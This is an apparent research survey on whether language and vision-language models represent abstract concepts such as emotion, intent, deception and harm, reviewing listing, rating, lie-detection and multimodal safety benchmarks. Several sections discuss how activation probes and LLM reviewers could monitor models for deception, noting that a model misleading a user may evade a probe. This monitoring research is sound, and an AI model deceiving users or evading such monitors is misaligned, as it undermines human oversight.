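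Vision training can also affect how confident a model is on plain text. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA does not reliably behave like its underlying language model when it receives no image, and that Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct was more overconfident than Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions. Judging by the names, however, only the vision model was instruction-tuned, which could also explain the difference in overconfidence. The Llama comparison may have the same problem.

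In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested matched pairs of text models and vision-trained models on text questions that require knowledge of categories, such as whether a scene with a cat in it contains an animal. The vision-trained models often answered better because they made better use of their knowledge of the categories, although that knowledge was much the same as the text models'.

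A VLM might answer more questions about a concept such as deception correctly than its text counterpart while representing the concept in the same way. Accuracy alone would then be a poor guide to whether a monitor that reads the concept from activations will work better on the VLM.

### A word can be abstract and still well represented

A low score on a concreteness axis doesn't show that a model fails to understand a word, because the axis measures only one property. People gave "untruthfulness" and "loving" the same concreteness rating, 1.73, so a perfect concreteness axis would give them the same score. The model can still distinguish the two words along other directions.

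A model can have a clear concreteness axis and also represent deceit precisely. In an invented example, activations have three entries: concreteness, whether someone has a false belief, and whether someone else intended it. "Knife" is (4.9, 0, 0), "misunderstanding" is (1.7, 1, 0) and "deceit" is (1.7, 1, 1). A concreteness probe uses only the first entry, so it can't separate the last two words. A deception probe with weights (0, 1, 1) and bias −1.5 gives "knife" −1.5, "misunderstanding" −0.5 and "deceit" 0.5, so only "deceit" scores above zero.

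Roy and colleagues used measures that don't test for this kind of precision. They treat tighter clusters as a sign of cleaner representation, but if training pulled "deceit", "misunderstanding" and "justice" together, the cluster would tighten and the words would be harder for a deception probe to tell apart. Widely spread attention could mean that a model represents "deceive" poorly, or that it is using information from the rest of the sentence about who knew what and who wanted whom to believe it.

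Concreteness can also make a model's overall resemblance to people look more informative than it is. Iaia and Choksi (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, used people's judgments to estimate how far a set of concrete and abstract nouns are from one another in meaning, and compared these distances with those inside language models. The two sets of distances were significantly aligned. Removing one factor at a time from the comparison showed that concreteness accounted for a substantial part of the alignment, while other standard word properties did not.

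A model could therefore score well largely by separating concrete words like "table" from abstract ones like "justice", even if it arranged the abstract words quite differently from the way people do. For a deception monitor, researchers should compare only words of similar concreteness and check whether the model, like people, places "deceit" closer to "betrayal" than to "misunderstanding".

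## Do models give abstract concepts the content that people give them?

A person who hears the word "guilt" may think of a knot in the stomach, a broken promise or a courtroom. A language model asked what the word brings to mind might mention a courtroom, a verdict and a sentence but leave out the feeling in the stomach. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for such differences by giving 21 language models a task that psychologists had given to people.

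### Listing what comes to mind

The nouns were English translations of 293 of the 296 German nouns in the listing study by Harpaintner and colleagues. Each model had to list four properties, situations or associations per noun, as spontaneously as possible and without synonyms, and repeated the whole list ten times. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the answers into the categories of the human study: sensory or motor content, internal states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations.

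Suppose that, when asked what they associate with "deception", a person writes "smirk", "feeling betrayed", "my old business partner" and "fox", while a model writes "fraud", "illusion", "propaganda" and "espionage". The person's answers fall into four categories: a smirk is visible, a feeling is an internal state, a partner is a social relation and a fox is a symbol. The model's answers are all verbal associations, which aren't wrong but leave out what deception looks and feels like.

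For each noun, the researchers computed the share of answers in each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns. The correlation does not depend on the overall level of the shares. If internal states make up 60% of people's answers for "guilt", 40% for "threat" and 20% for "theory", a model with 30%, 20% and 10% correlates perfectly with people, even though it mentions internal states half as often. A model with 10%, 20% and 30% has the same average as the first model but a correlation of −1 with people. Models can therefore differ from people both in how often they mention internal states and in which nouns they mention them for.

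Across the 21 models, verbal associations were more common than in people's answers, and internal states and emotions were rarer. Sensory and social answers were about as common as in people's, but the models often gave them for different nouns. Averaged over the four categories, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.20 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.37 for Llama 3.1 70B. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. They also compared leading models from three companies, which resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

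Using a model to sort the answers doesn't explain the gap. Flash-Lite agreed with an expert's labels on 67% of answers, while the two coders in the German study agreed on 77%. But when the researchers recoded the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.

A more serious concern is that people had answered in German and the models in English, and a translated noun can bring different things to mind. The second experiment avoided this problem by using English words from a 2024 study by Kelly and others. In a guessing game, each participant gave five short clues to help a partner guess the word. On 236 abstract words, the best model's correlation with people was 0.33 in the paper's main text and 0.36 in its full results, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. Participants were told not to list whatever came to mind, so this experiment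 provides less evidence about spontaneous associations. But it does show that the gap isn't limited to one set of words or one way of coding the answers.

The guessing game also included 119 concrete words, and all 21 models came closer to people on these than on the abstract ones. The average correlation was 0.43 for concrete words and 0.24 for abstract ones. But models also describe concrete things differently from people. Even the best model reached only 0.53 on the concrete words, compared with 0.92 for people, so Chlapanis and colleagues' conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts is too strong.

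### How large is the gap?

The figures for people compare averages over groups, and averaging removes much of the difference between individuals. The second experiment used answers from about 30 people per word and the first from only ten, so it is odd that the first has the higher ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of N people:

r_N = N × r₁ / (1 + (N − 1) × r₁)

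where r₁ is the typical correlation between two individuals. A value of 0.91 for groups of 30 implies that r₁ is about 0.25, and putting this back into the formula gives 0.77 for groups of ten. Chlapanis and colleagues computed the 0.91 from individual people's answers, but had to estimate the 0.97 from published summaries. If people were about equally consistent in both studies, the ceiling in the first is probably closer to 0.77. The best model would still be at less than half of it.

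The same reasoning implies that one person's clues would correlate with the average of 30 other people at only about 0.48. The best model's 0.36 is below this, but much closer to it than to 0.91. This may be the fairer comparison, because a model is in effect a single participant, as Xu and colleagues point out about rating tasks. Running it ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. However, repetition removes some of the randomness in a model's answers, which gives it an advantage over a person who answers once. Individual quirks also can't explain why models from different companies were unusual in the same way.

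Larger models did no better overall. Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters, 0.29 with 12 billion and 0.20 with 27 billion. Llama 3.1 improved with size, from 0.28 to 0.37, but the score of OpenAI's open-weight model fell from 0.30 with 20 billion parameters to 0.20 with 120 billion. Chlapanis and colleagues consider the reliance on verbal associations a natural result of training models to predict words from other words, and think more text will probably not close the gap.

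Word prediction can't be the whole explanation, because all 21 models learned that way and the highest correlation is nearly twice the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.35, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.22. One possible reason is that companies later train models to give neutral, informative answers, which might make them list fewer feelings. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions would test this.

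### Knowing that a word is emotional

A model that leaves emotions out of its lists may still be able to identify emotional words. To test this, Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate 751 nouns from a 2017 study by Troche and others. For each noun, the models scored their agreement from 1 to 7 with 14 statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The statements covered morality, thought and social life as well as colour, sound, movement and time.

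The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with people at 0.76 on average. The paper's main text puts the human ceiling at 0.89, but its appendix gives an average of 0.78 over the 14 dimensions. By the appendix figure, the model correlates with people nearly as well as they correlate with one another.

The table shows correlations with people for nine of the models.

| Model | Accepts images | Listing, 293 abstract nouns | Clues, abstract words | Clues, concrete words | Ratings, 751 nouns |
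|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | yes | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | yes | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
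| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The listing and rating tasks have little in common, as the two Gemma models show. Gemma 3 27B came last of the 21 models at listing but did well at rating. Gemma 3 4B came last at rating but was closer to people than the larger model on both sets of abstract words.

Larger models did better on the ratings, mainly on the sensory dimensions. The correlation for these rose from −0.09 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.70 in the largest. For the group of dimensions that includes emotion, morality and thought, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.78, so even the smallest model was fairly good at identifying which nouns are emotional or moral.

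People also know much more about a thing than they mention. Someone describing an elephant will seldom say that it has a heart, but will agree at once if asked. A list shows what comes to mind first, while a rating shows what a person can work out when asked about it.

The rating and listing tasks can give different results because a list includes only the language model's likeliest answers. Suppose that after "guilt", the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "verdict", 0.25 to "crime", 0.20 to "court", 0.15 to "trial" and 0.10 to "shame". A list of the top four would leave out "shame", even though the model connects it to guilt. The rating prompt already contains the words "human emotion", so the attention layers can combine them with what the model has learned about "guilt", and the model only has to judge how well the two go together. The listing prompt contains nothing that favours emotions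 over legal terms.

The tasks aren't perfectly comparable because they used different nouns. The rated nouns include concrete ones, so a model can get a decent correlation for colour or touch just by rating "apple" higher than "justice". That doesn't work in the first listing task, which had only abstract nouns. Running both tasks on the same abstract nouns would show more clearly how much information the models have but don't list.

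### Emotion and the senses inside Gemma 3

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this knowledge in the activations of the 4B and 12B Gemma 3 models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google had trained. They started with 426 nouns that people had given extreme ratings, for example as very emotional, very social or very abstract. For each noun, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ten sentences that ended in it and made it easy to guess. One sentence for "surprise" describes people jumping out of the dark on someone's birthday. The researchers removed the final noun and recorded which SAE features were active just before the model would have produced it. They kept features that were usually active for at least five nouns of the same kind.

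They then prompted the models for properties of the 751 rated nouns and compared each feature's activity at the end of the prompt with the human ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with the human ratings. Correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. Some features tracked the human ratings better than the model's own ratings did.

These prompts asked for free lists and didn't name emotion or any other dimension. So just as the models begin a list, their activations contain information about how emotional the noun is, even though emotions are underrepresented in their answers.

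The features don't match the dimensions as neatly as the dimensions' names suggest. The researchers describe several that anyone can inspect on Neuronpedia, a website for SAE features. One correlates with the sensory ratings at 0.58 and responds mainly to food. Another correlates with the social ratings at 0.38 and responds to family relations, and a third correlates with time at 0.37 and responds to advantages and setbacks. A food feature can track sensory ratings quite well across a mixed list of nouns, because foods have a taste and a smell and "theory" has neither, but it wouldn't help a model recognise a menacing tone of voice. Of these features, the one that correlates best with internal states, at 0.65, responds to motivation and to both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so it doesn't separate fear from joy.

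The researchers tested whether the features affect what the model writes by holding one at a time at a high value while Gemma 3 4B listed properties. The social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7%, and the internal-state feature raised the share of internal-state answers by 9.4%. The share of sensory or motor answers rose by 5.3% with the sensory feature and 4.7% with the motor feature. The researchers usually set a feature to twice its typical activity for the noun that activated it most. At that strength, the internal-state feature stopped the model from following the instructions properly, so they halved the setting for that feature.

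Chlapanis and colleagues treat steering only as a check on the features. They don't count the result as closing the gap, because forcing a feature to activate overrides what the model does by itself. They also call the SAE evidence exploratory, partly because it covers only one family of models.

### Ratings of the senses and the body

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that text models' ratings of emotion were better than their ratings of taste or touch. This suggests that abstract content is not the main weakness of text models. The article is the journal version of the earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and adds two Google models: PaLM 2, trained on text, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on text and images.

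The models rated words on seven dimensions not tied to a specific sense or movement, including pleasantness, excitement and concreteness. They also rated how strongly people experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse than people.

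| Dimensions | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM 2 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Actions (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All four models agreed with people this well on how pleasant a word is and how exciting or calming it is. The text-only models matched people in none of the 22 comparisons on the senses and actions and in six of the 14 on the other dimensions, so text doesn't give a model everything outside the senses either.

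A word's concreteness had no clear overall effect on how well the models agreed with people. The earlier version of the study had reported lower agreement for abstract words, but the fuller analysis in the journal did not confirm this as a general effect. In these ratings, the models agreed less with people about content related to the senses and the body, for both abstract and concrete words. The models did worse on abstract words when they had to choose the content themselves, as in the guessing game.

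Newer models come close to people's ratings on much of the sensory content. In the ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated with people at 0.88 on the sensory dimensions but at only 0.12 on the one dimension about bodily movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe how they move, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. If so, models may rate the emotional side of harm well but have trouble with its bodily side, such as flinching or struggling.

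### Did training on images help?

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of training on images by comparing two models trained on them, GPT-4 and Gemini, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 respectively. They first measured how visual each of the 18 dimensions is by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for sight. Ratings of how easily people can imagine a thing had a correlation of 0.69 with sight ratings, while taste ratings had a correlation of 0.01. GPT-4 and Gemini improved most on the most visual dimensions. A dimension's correlation with sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

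Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute. For this, the models compared should differ only in whether they learned from images, but the companies have again disclosed too little about the training to confirm that they do.

Model size could explain at least part of the improvement. In the ratings by Chlapanis and colleagues, the correlation between text-only Llama 3.1 and people on sensory dimensions rose from −0.16 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion. For Qwen3, also text-only, it rose from 0.32 with 4 billion to 0.81 with 8 billion. If better text models improve most on sensory dimensions anyway, GPT-4 might have shown much the same pattern without any pictures. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only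 model, performs about as well as GPT-4.

Some of the models' difficulty may also come from producing the ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training language models on a sample of human sensory and motor ratings considerably improved their performance. The training might have reorganised how the models represent words, or it might mostly have taught them how people use the rating scale.

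The listing experiments can't show what images contribute either, because the prompts contained only text and the models differ in size, age and training data as well as in whether they accept images. Fifteen of the 21 models accept images, including GPT-5.4 and all the Claude, Gemini and Gemma models. These fifteen also gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions, so accepting images has not removed the gap.

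The text model Qwen3 and the vision model Qwen3-VL are the closest to a matched pair. At 8 billion parameters, the text model was closer to people on both sets of abstract words and in the ratings, and the two tied on concrete words. At 4 billion parameters, the text model was again closer to people on abstract words (0.31 to 0.30 in the listing task and 0.22 to 0.19 in the guessing game), but the vision model was closer on concrete words (0.35 to 0.32). This fits the pattern in small models, where pictures help mainly with concrete words. But most of the differences are small, and the vision models had different later training, so something other than images could explain them.

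### Does a monitor need human-like content?

A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on the features the model would list for a concept. The features people associate with a concept can also be poor evidence of it. People may associate deception with a smirk, for example, but a woman selling a car with a false odometer reading can look friendly. A model that associates deception with forged records may be more likely to detect the fraud.

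Content matters more when the monitor is used on cases unlike those it was trained on. Suppose a model represents deception mostly through its links to fraud, courts and espionage. A probe trained on swindlers' emails would probably work on other swindles, but it might miss the deception when an engineer tells her manager that a bridge "passed every test we ran" after skipping the one test it would have failed. Her sentence is true and contains none of the vocabulary of fraud. To recognise the deception, a model has to represent what she knows and what she wants her manager to believe. Models mention internal states like these less often than people do.

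The ratings and the SAE features give some reason to expect that a model can represent such states even if it doesn't mention them. The evidence is indirect because it concerns how emotional or social a single noun is. Knowing that "guilt" is an emotional word is much easier than working out from a conversation that one person wants to mislead another. Chlapanis and colleagues also report averages over hundreds of nouns, which could hide a difference between good performance on "guilt" and bad performance on "deception".

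If models use such knowledge mainly when a question points to it, monitoring methods should include such a question. A language model that reviews another model's conversations may do better if it is told to identify what each person knows and what the speaker wants the other to believe than if it is told to summarise anything suspicious. A researcher training a probe could record activations after such a question instead of during ordinary reading. This would help only with deception that the model can recognise in a text. A model that is itself misleading a user may never be asked such a question, and the probe would then have to work on activations produced without one.

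## Can models recognise abstract concepts in pictures?

To test whether a model can recognise deception, intent or harm in a picture, researchers need pictures that people agree show these concepts. Such pictures are hard to get because people depict abstract concepts in very different ways and read different concepts into the same picture.

### What pictures of abstract words look like

Tater and colleagues (2024) compared pictures of concrete and abstract nouns from Flickr and Bing's image search. They described each picture in several ways, including by its colours, its textures and a vector computed by a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network trained to classify images. For each picture, they found the most similar pictures in the collection and counted how many belonged to the same noun. If pictures of bananas look alike, the pictures most similar to any one of them should mostly show bananas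 too.

With the ViT's vectors and 25 Bing pictures per noun, only 26.4% of the nearest neighbours of a concrete noun's pictures belonged to the same noun, compared with 2.8% for abstract nouns. With 25 Flickr pictures per noun, the figures were 6.7% and 3.7%. Choosing neighbours at random would give about 0.1%, so pictures of the same abstract noun do have something in common, though nearly all their nearest neighbours belong to other nouns.

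The researchers also tested whether a classifier could identify abstract nouns using only measures of how much each noun's pictures differed from one another, without being told what the pictures showed. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the Bing pictures it scored 0.83 with simple features such as colour and texture, and 0.85 when they added the ViT. On the same number of Flickr pictures it scored only 0.64 and 0.63. A classifier like this can learn that "guilt" is an abstract noun but cannot tell a picture of guilt from a picture of courage.

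The researchers examined 18 nouns more closely, including "intention". They showed 13 people two very different pictures for each noun and asked why the pictures differed. Ten of them said the pictures for "intention" differed because the word is hard to depict. People who illustrate such a concept often write the word in the image, so a model can give the right label just by reading it.

Other participants described single pictures in one word. For a picture of bananas, "banana" came up 13 times. For a picture tagged "intention" on Flickr, the most common answers were "sky" (six times) and "sea" (five), and "good intention" came up once. A few people answered "quotes" or "words", so the picture apparently had writing on it. If a model labelled this picture "beach", its answer would be consistent with most people's, but a benchmark that uses the Flickr tag as the right answer would mark it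 wrong.

### What people and models see in the same picture

Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025), in *AbsVis*, collected the concepts that pictures evoke. They chose 675 Flickr photographs, three for each of 225 nouns. For each photograph, five people each named three concepts that it conveyed and explained their choices. Two vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, did the same. This produced 14,175 concepts with explanations, 10,125 from people and 4,050 from the models.

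People often drew on personal experience and seldom named the same concepts for a photograph. On average, only 10% of their concepts came from more than one person, while 22% of the concepts from one model also came from the other. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the researchers calculated them differently and people supplied 15 concepts per picture, while each model supplied three. People's concepts for each picture were also more varied in meaning, but by a smaller margin. The average similarity between concepts was 0.15 for people, 0.17 for LLaVA and 0.22 for Qwen.

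The models did more than name objects. On the five-point concreteness scale, where lower scores are more abstract, LLaVA's concepts averaged 2.22, people's 2.76 and Qwen's 2.83. The averages exclude concepts that had no rating, including 31% of LLaVA's.

The researchers then asked new participants to pick the best and worst concepts from sets of four for 63 of the photographs. A concept that both people and models had named came first for 26 photographs, one that only a model had named for 24, and one that only people had named for 13. The human-only concepts did worse than these counts suggest, because they made up about 60% of the candidates. When the participants also read the explanations, the counts changed to 39, 18 and 6 respectively.

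This doesn't mean the models understood the photographs better, because the concepts that best fit a picture were probably ones that both groups named, which left the more personal ones in the human-only group. The models also wrote longer explanations, averaging 28 words for LLaVA and 20 for Qwen compared with 12 for people, and participants tended to prefer longer ones. A preference test like this favours interpretations that many people accept, which is reasonable for a concept like solitude. It can be misleading for an intention, because the person in the picture had a particular intention whatever viewers think.

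### Inferring what someone intends

Research on recognising intent has used both photographs and video. *IntentQA* (2026) mentions Intentonomy, a collection of social-media images for studying how visual information helps in recognising people's intent, and describes its own dataset of questions about videos. According to *IntentVLM* (2026), the questions cover what intention explains an action, how an intention leads to an outcome, what a person will do next, and what someone intended earlier. People choose the expected answer from a list only 78.5% of the time. A model that scored 78% would therefore be about as good as a person at this test, and its remaining errors could come from flaws in the questions.

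The newer *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on things that a picture or video implies without showing them, such as why a man stops running after a bus. Models and people answered in their own words, and another model graded the answers against a list of required points. Twenty people got 93.1% of the 522 questions right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. It got only 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures and videos, so it couldn't have guessed most answers from the wording.

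The table shows results for all questions and for those on social understanding, which cover intentions, beliefs, roles and norms.

| | All questions | Social understanding |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.0% | 21.0% |

Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models. People also scored a little lower on it than they did overall, so some of its questions may have less certain answers, but that can't explain a gap of more than 40 points.

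Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to errors of perception (such as mistaking which way a person is facing), 41% to errors in inferring what isn't visible, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correct observations. For questions about intentions and beliefs, the most common causes were missing a decisive cue (39%), misreading the intent itself (23%) and misidentifying an object or person (22%). Perception may account for more of the errors about intent than these categories suggest, because the researchers count a missed cue as a failure of inference even when the model failed to notice something visible, such as a man watching a guard.

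Tests that let models inspect the images more closely support this. Claude Fable 5.1's score on a subset of the questions rose from 41.2% to 57.7% when it ran in software that let it work in many steps and zoom in on parts of a picture. Its score on the social questions rose by 22 points. Across four such setups, errors from missed cues fell from 154 to 110. The models also did far more reasoning in some of these setups, which could explain part of the gain. GPT-6 Astra's score on intentions and beliefs rose from 31% to 45% when the researchers increased only its reasoning effort, although Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not improve in the same way.

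### Judging lies from video

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) cite an accuracy of about 54% for people detecting lies, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They tested models on two sets of videos. One has 121 clips from real trials, in which a guilty verdict counts as evidence that the speaker lied and an acquittal or exoneration as evidence that the speaker told the truth. The other has 320 clips of people whom experimenters told to lie or be honest about someone they liked or disliked.

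Given only the video and no training examples, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL were right on 50% to 52% of the clips in both sets. Adding the transcript raised their accuracy on the trials to about 64%. This gain shows what the transcript adds to the video. The table shows what the video adds to the transcript, by comparing methods that use only the transcript with the same methods when they also have visual information. It covers two small networks that the researchers trained for the task and three language models, for which the visual information was a written summary of the video.

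| Method | Trials: transcript only | Trials: with visual information | Instructed lies: transcript only | Instructed lies: with visual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (also given sound) | 64.5% | 83.5% | 64.1% | 60.4% |
| BiLSTM (also given sound) | 69.4% | 77.1% | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 69.4% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 69.6% | 66.9% | 54.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 68.9% | 62.6% | 51.7% | 51.9% |

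Video clearly helped the small networks on the trials, but not on the instructed lies. It made all three language models worse on the trials and hardly affected their results on the instructed lies.

The summaries explain part of this. In one clip, LLaVA-NeXT-Video described a calm woman who made few hand gestures, while human annotators had recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex hand movements. The large models also received few frames. Qwen2-VL learned from two per second, while the small networks had ten. These are problems of perception, but perceiving the gestures might not be enough, because people see them and still detect lies little better than chance.

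Miah and colleagues think the small networks picked up fleeting expressions that speakers in real trials couldn't suppress. But clips from one trial can share a speaker, a room and a camera, so the networks may have recognised the trial rather than the lie. The labels are also doubtful, since an innocent defendant who tells the truth but is convicted counts as a liar. The labels for the instructed lies are more reliable because the experimenters knew who was lying, but those speakers had little to lose.

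In *ThinkDeception*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model specifically for this task. It learned to describe a speaker's words, face and voice in turn, and then to look for conflicts between them. They trained it on two collections of videos and tested it on those and on two it had not trained on, the trial clips and a game show in which celebrities bluff. Its average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 49.2% for the model it started from and 47.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 71.2% on the trials and 69.4% on the game show. Three earlier methods tested in the same way reached only about 60% on the trials, while the small network that Miah and colleagues trained on clips from the same set scored 83.5%. That gap fits the suspicion that the small network had learned something specific to those clips.

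The large general models in this comparison date from 2025 and had no training for the task, so the results are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. The trained model was rewarded during training for mentioning a conflict between words and behaviour when the label was "deceptive", and penalised for mentioning one when the label was "truthful". Mentioning a conflict is therefore almost equivalent to answering "deceptive", so the model's explanation isn't independent support for its verdict. The signs it uses, such as a forced smile or a shaky voice, would also be absent from a forged invoice or an AI agent's false report.

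### Harmless apart, harmful together

Harm often depends on the combination of a picture and a request. "How should I serve this?" is a harmless question about fresh fish but a dangerous one about spoiled fish, though asking for a description of the spoiled fish is harmless. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the text are each safe but can lead to an unsafe answer when combined. *SafeRI* (2026) uses another benchmark, with 1,960 request-image pairs split equally between safe and unsafe situations. It averages accuracy over the two halves, so a model that refuses everything scores 50%.

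A high score may not show that a model combined the image and the text. *VLSBench* (2024) found that training models on text alone was enough to solve the multimodal safety tests then in common use, because the written request revealed the danger. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that in five newer benchmarks the image alone predicted the label. In MSSBench, each of the 578 images examined had the same label for every request. In MMSafeAware, a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe cases perfectly using only coarse colour statistics.

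Using the same photograph with a harmless and a harmful request removes this shortcut but creates another, because the wording alone can be enough to tell the requests apart. For 198 such pairs, a linear probe trained on a VLM's activations reached an AUC of 0.96 when the researchers had replaced every photograph with a plain grey rectangle.

They therefore built groups of four cases that cross two scenes with two requests. In the fish example, only serving the spoiled fish is unsafe:

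| | "Describe this" | "How should I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh fish | safe | safe |
| Spoiled fish | safe | unsafe |

A detector that uses only the picture gives both spoiled-fish cases the same score, so it can rank the unsafe one first only half the time. The same is true of a detector that uses only the request. AUC is much less strict. The picture-only detector ranks the unsafe case above both fresh-fish cases and ties it with the other spoiled-fish case, so its AUC is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83, which looks respectable even though the detector ignores the request.

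Probes on two small VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% and 93.0% of the groups, so the activations contain information about both the scene and the request. But probes still reached 93.0% and 85.9% when Zhang and colleagues had each model process the image and the text separately and gave the probe both results side by side. A probe can do this by adding a score for the image to a score for the text. If spoiled fish and serving each add one point, the unsafe case gets two points and the others get one or none, and nothing has to represent why serving spoiled fish is dangerous.

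A harder test would make the danger of a request depend on the picture. Switching a machine on is dangerous if a worker's hand is inside it, while switching it off is dangerous if it is keeping a patient alive. Swapping the two requests makes both cases safe. Adding a fixed score for each picture to a fixed score for each request cannot rank both dangerous cases above both safe ones, because the two dangerous totals have the same sum as the two safe totals. The scores above come from probes, so they don't show whether the models would answer the dangerous requests.

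### When people disagree about the answer

In AbsVis, five people rated how well a photograph represented each concept, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "strongly". Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.19. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is how often two raters agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they used the four ratings equally often, Pₑ would be 0.25, and a kappa of 0.19 would mean that two people gave the same rating only about 39% of the time.

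Disagreement among the people who label pictures limits the score that a model with human-like judgment can get. Suppose five people label 100 photographs as menacing or not. They all agree on 50 and split three to two on the others, and the majority decides each label. A model that answers like a randomly chosen member of the group will be right on the first 50 and on 60% of the rest, so it scores 80%. A researcher who expects 100%, as they might for pictures of bananas, would wrongly conclude that the model fails to recognise menace in a fifth of the photographs.

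Averages over many people can still be stable. When AbsVis split the best-and-worst choices into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.88. A benchmark for mercy or menace could record how many people chose each reading, rather than one right answer, and compare the model's answers with those counts.

Labels for harm have further problems. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) automatically labelled captions and images as safe or unsafe, and compared these labels with the majority vote of three people. They matched for 86% of captions but only 81% of images. If the automatic labels were treated as correct, a detector that always agreed with the human majority would score only 81% on those images. *Just a strange pic* (2025) argues that fixed safety categories hide the moral and contextual reasons behind people's judgments, and recommends asking separately about harm to oneself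 and harm to others. People also disagree about whether answers are harmful. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated each reply from several models. They disagreed most often over whether a reply was a full refusal or a harmless answer. For one model, they also disagreed considerably about which replies were severely harmful.

Benchmarks can reduce disagreement over answers by keeping only clear cases. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* required reviewers to agree unanimously and kept only 522 of 3,466 proposed questions. This makes the models' low scores more convincing, since people agree on the answers. But Guo and colleagues point out that their results on intentions and beliefs measure agreement with annotators, not the truth about the people in the pictures. Keeping only clear cases also removes the ambiguous scenes that a monitor would have to deal with.

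### A hand in another person's bag

Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a crowded railway platform looking up at the departure board, while a man behind her seems to have his hand in her shoulder bag. He may be stealing her purse, but he may also be her husband getting out the tickets, or a stranger putting back a glove she dropped. Or his hand may be behind the bag and only look as if it is inside because of the camera angle.

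If a hand is behind a bag and the model describes it as inside, the model has misperceived the scene. Mistaking overlap in the picture for contact in space caused 9% of errors in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Letting models zoom in hardly reduced these errors (from 102 to 101), because enlarging a flat picture doesn't restore its depth.

Now suppose the hand is in the bag, and the man is watching the woman's face and hiding his arm under a folded coat. A model that reports all of this and concludes that he is helping her has failed at inference. If the woman is instead holding the bag open for him, the model could make the opposite mistake and conclude that he is stealing. People mostly write about a hand in someone else's bag when something has gone missing, so a model trained on their accounts may infer theft too readily.

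The label may also be wrong. Suppose seven of ten annotators label a picture of a man and a woman "theft", but the man is her husband. A model that answers "theft" gets a point even though the accusation is false, while a model that answers "I can't tell from this picture" gets none. The second answer would be more useful to an operator deciding whether to call the police.

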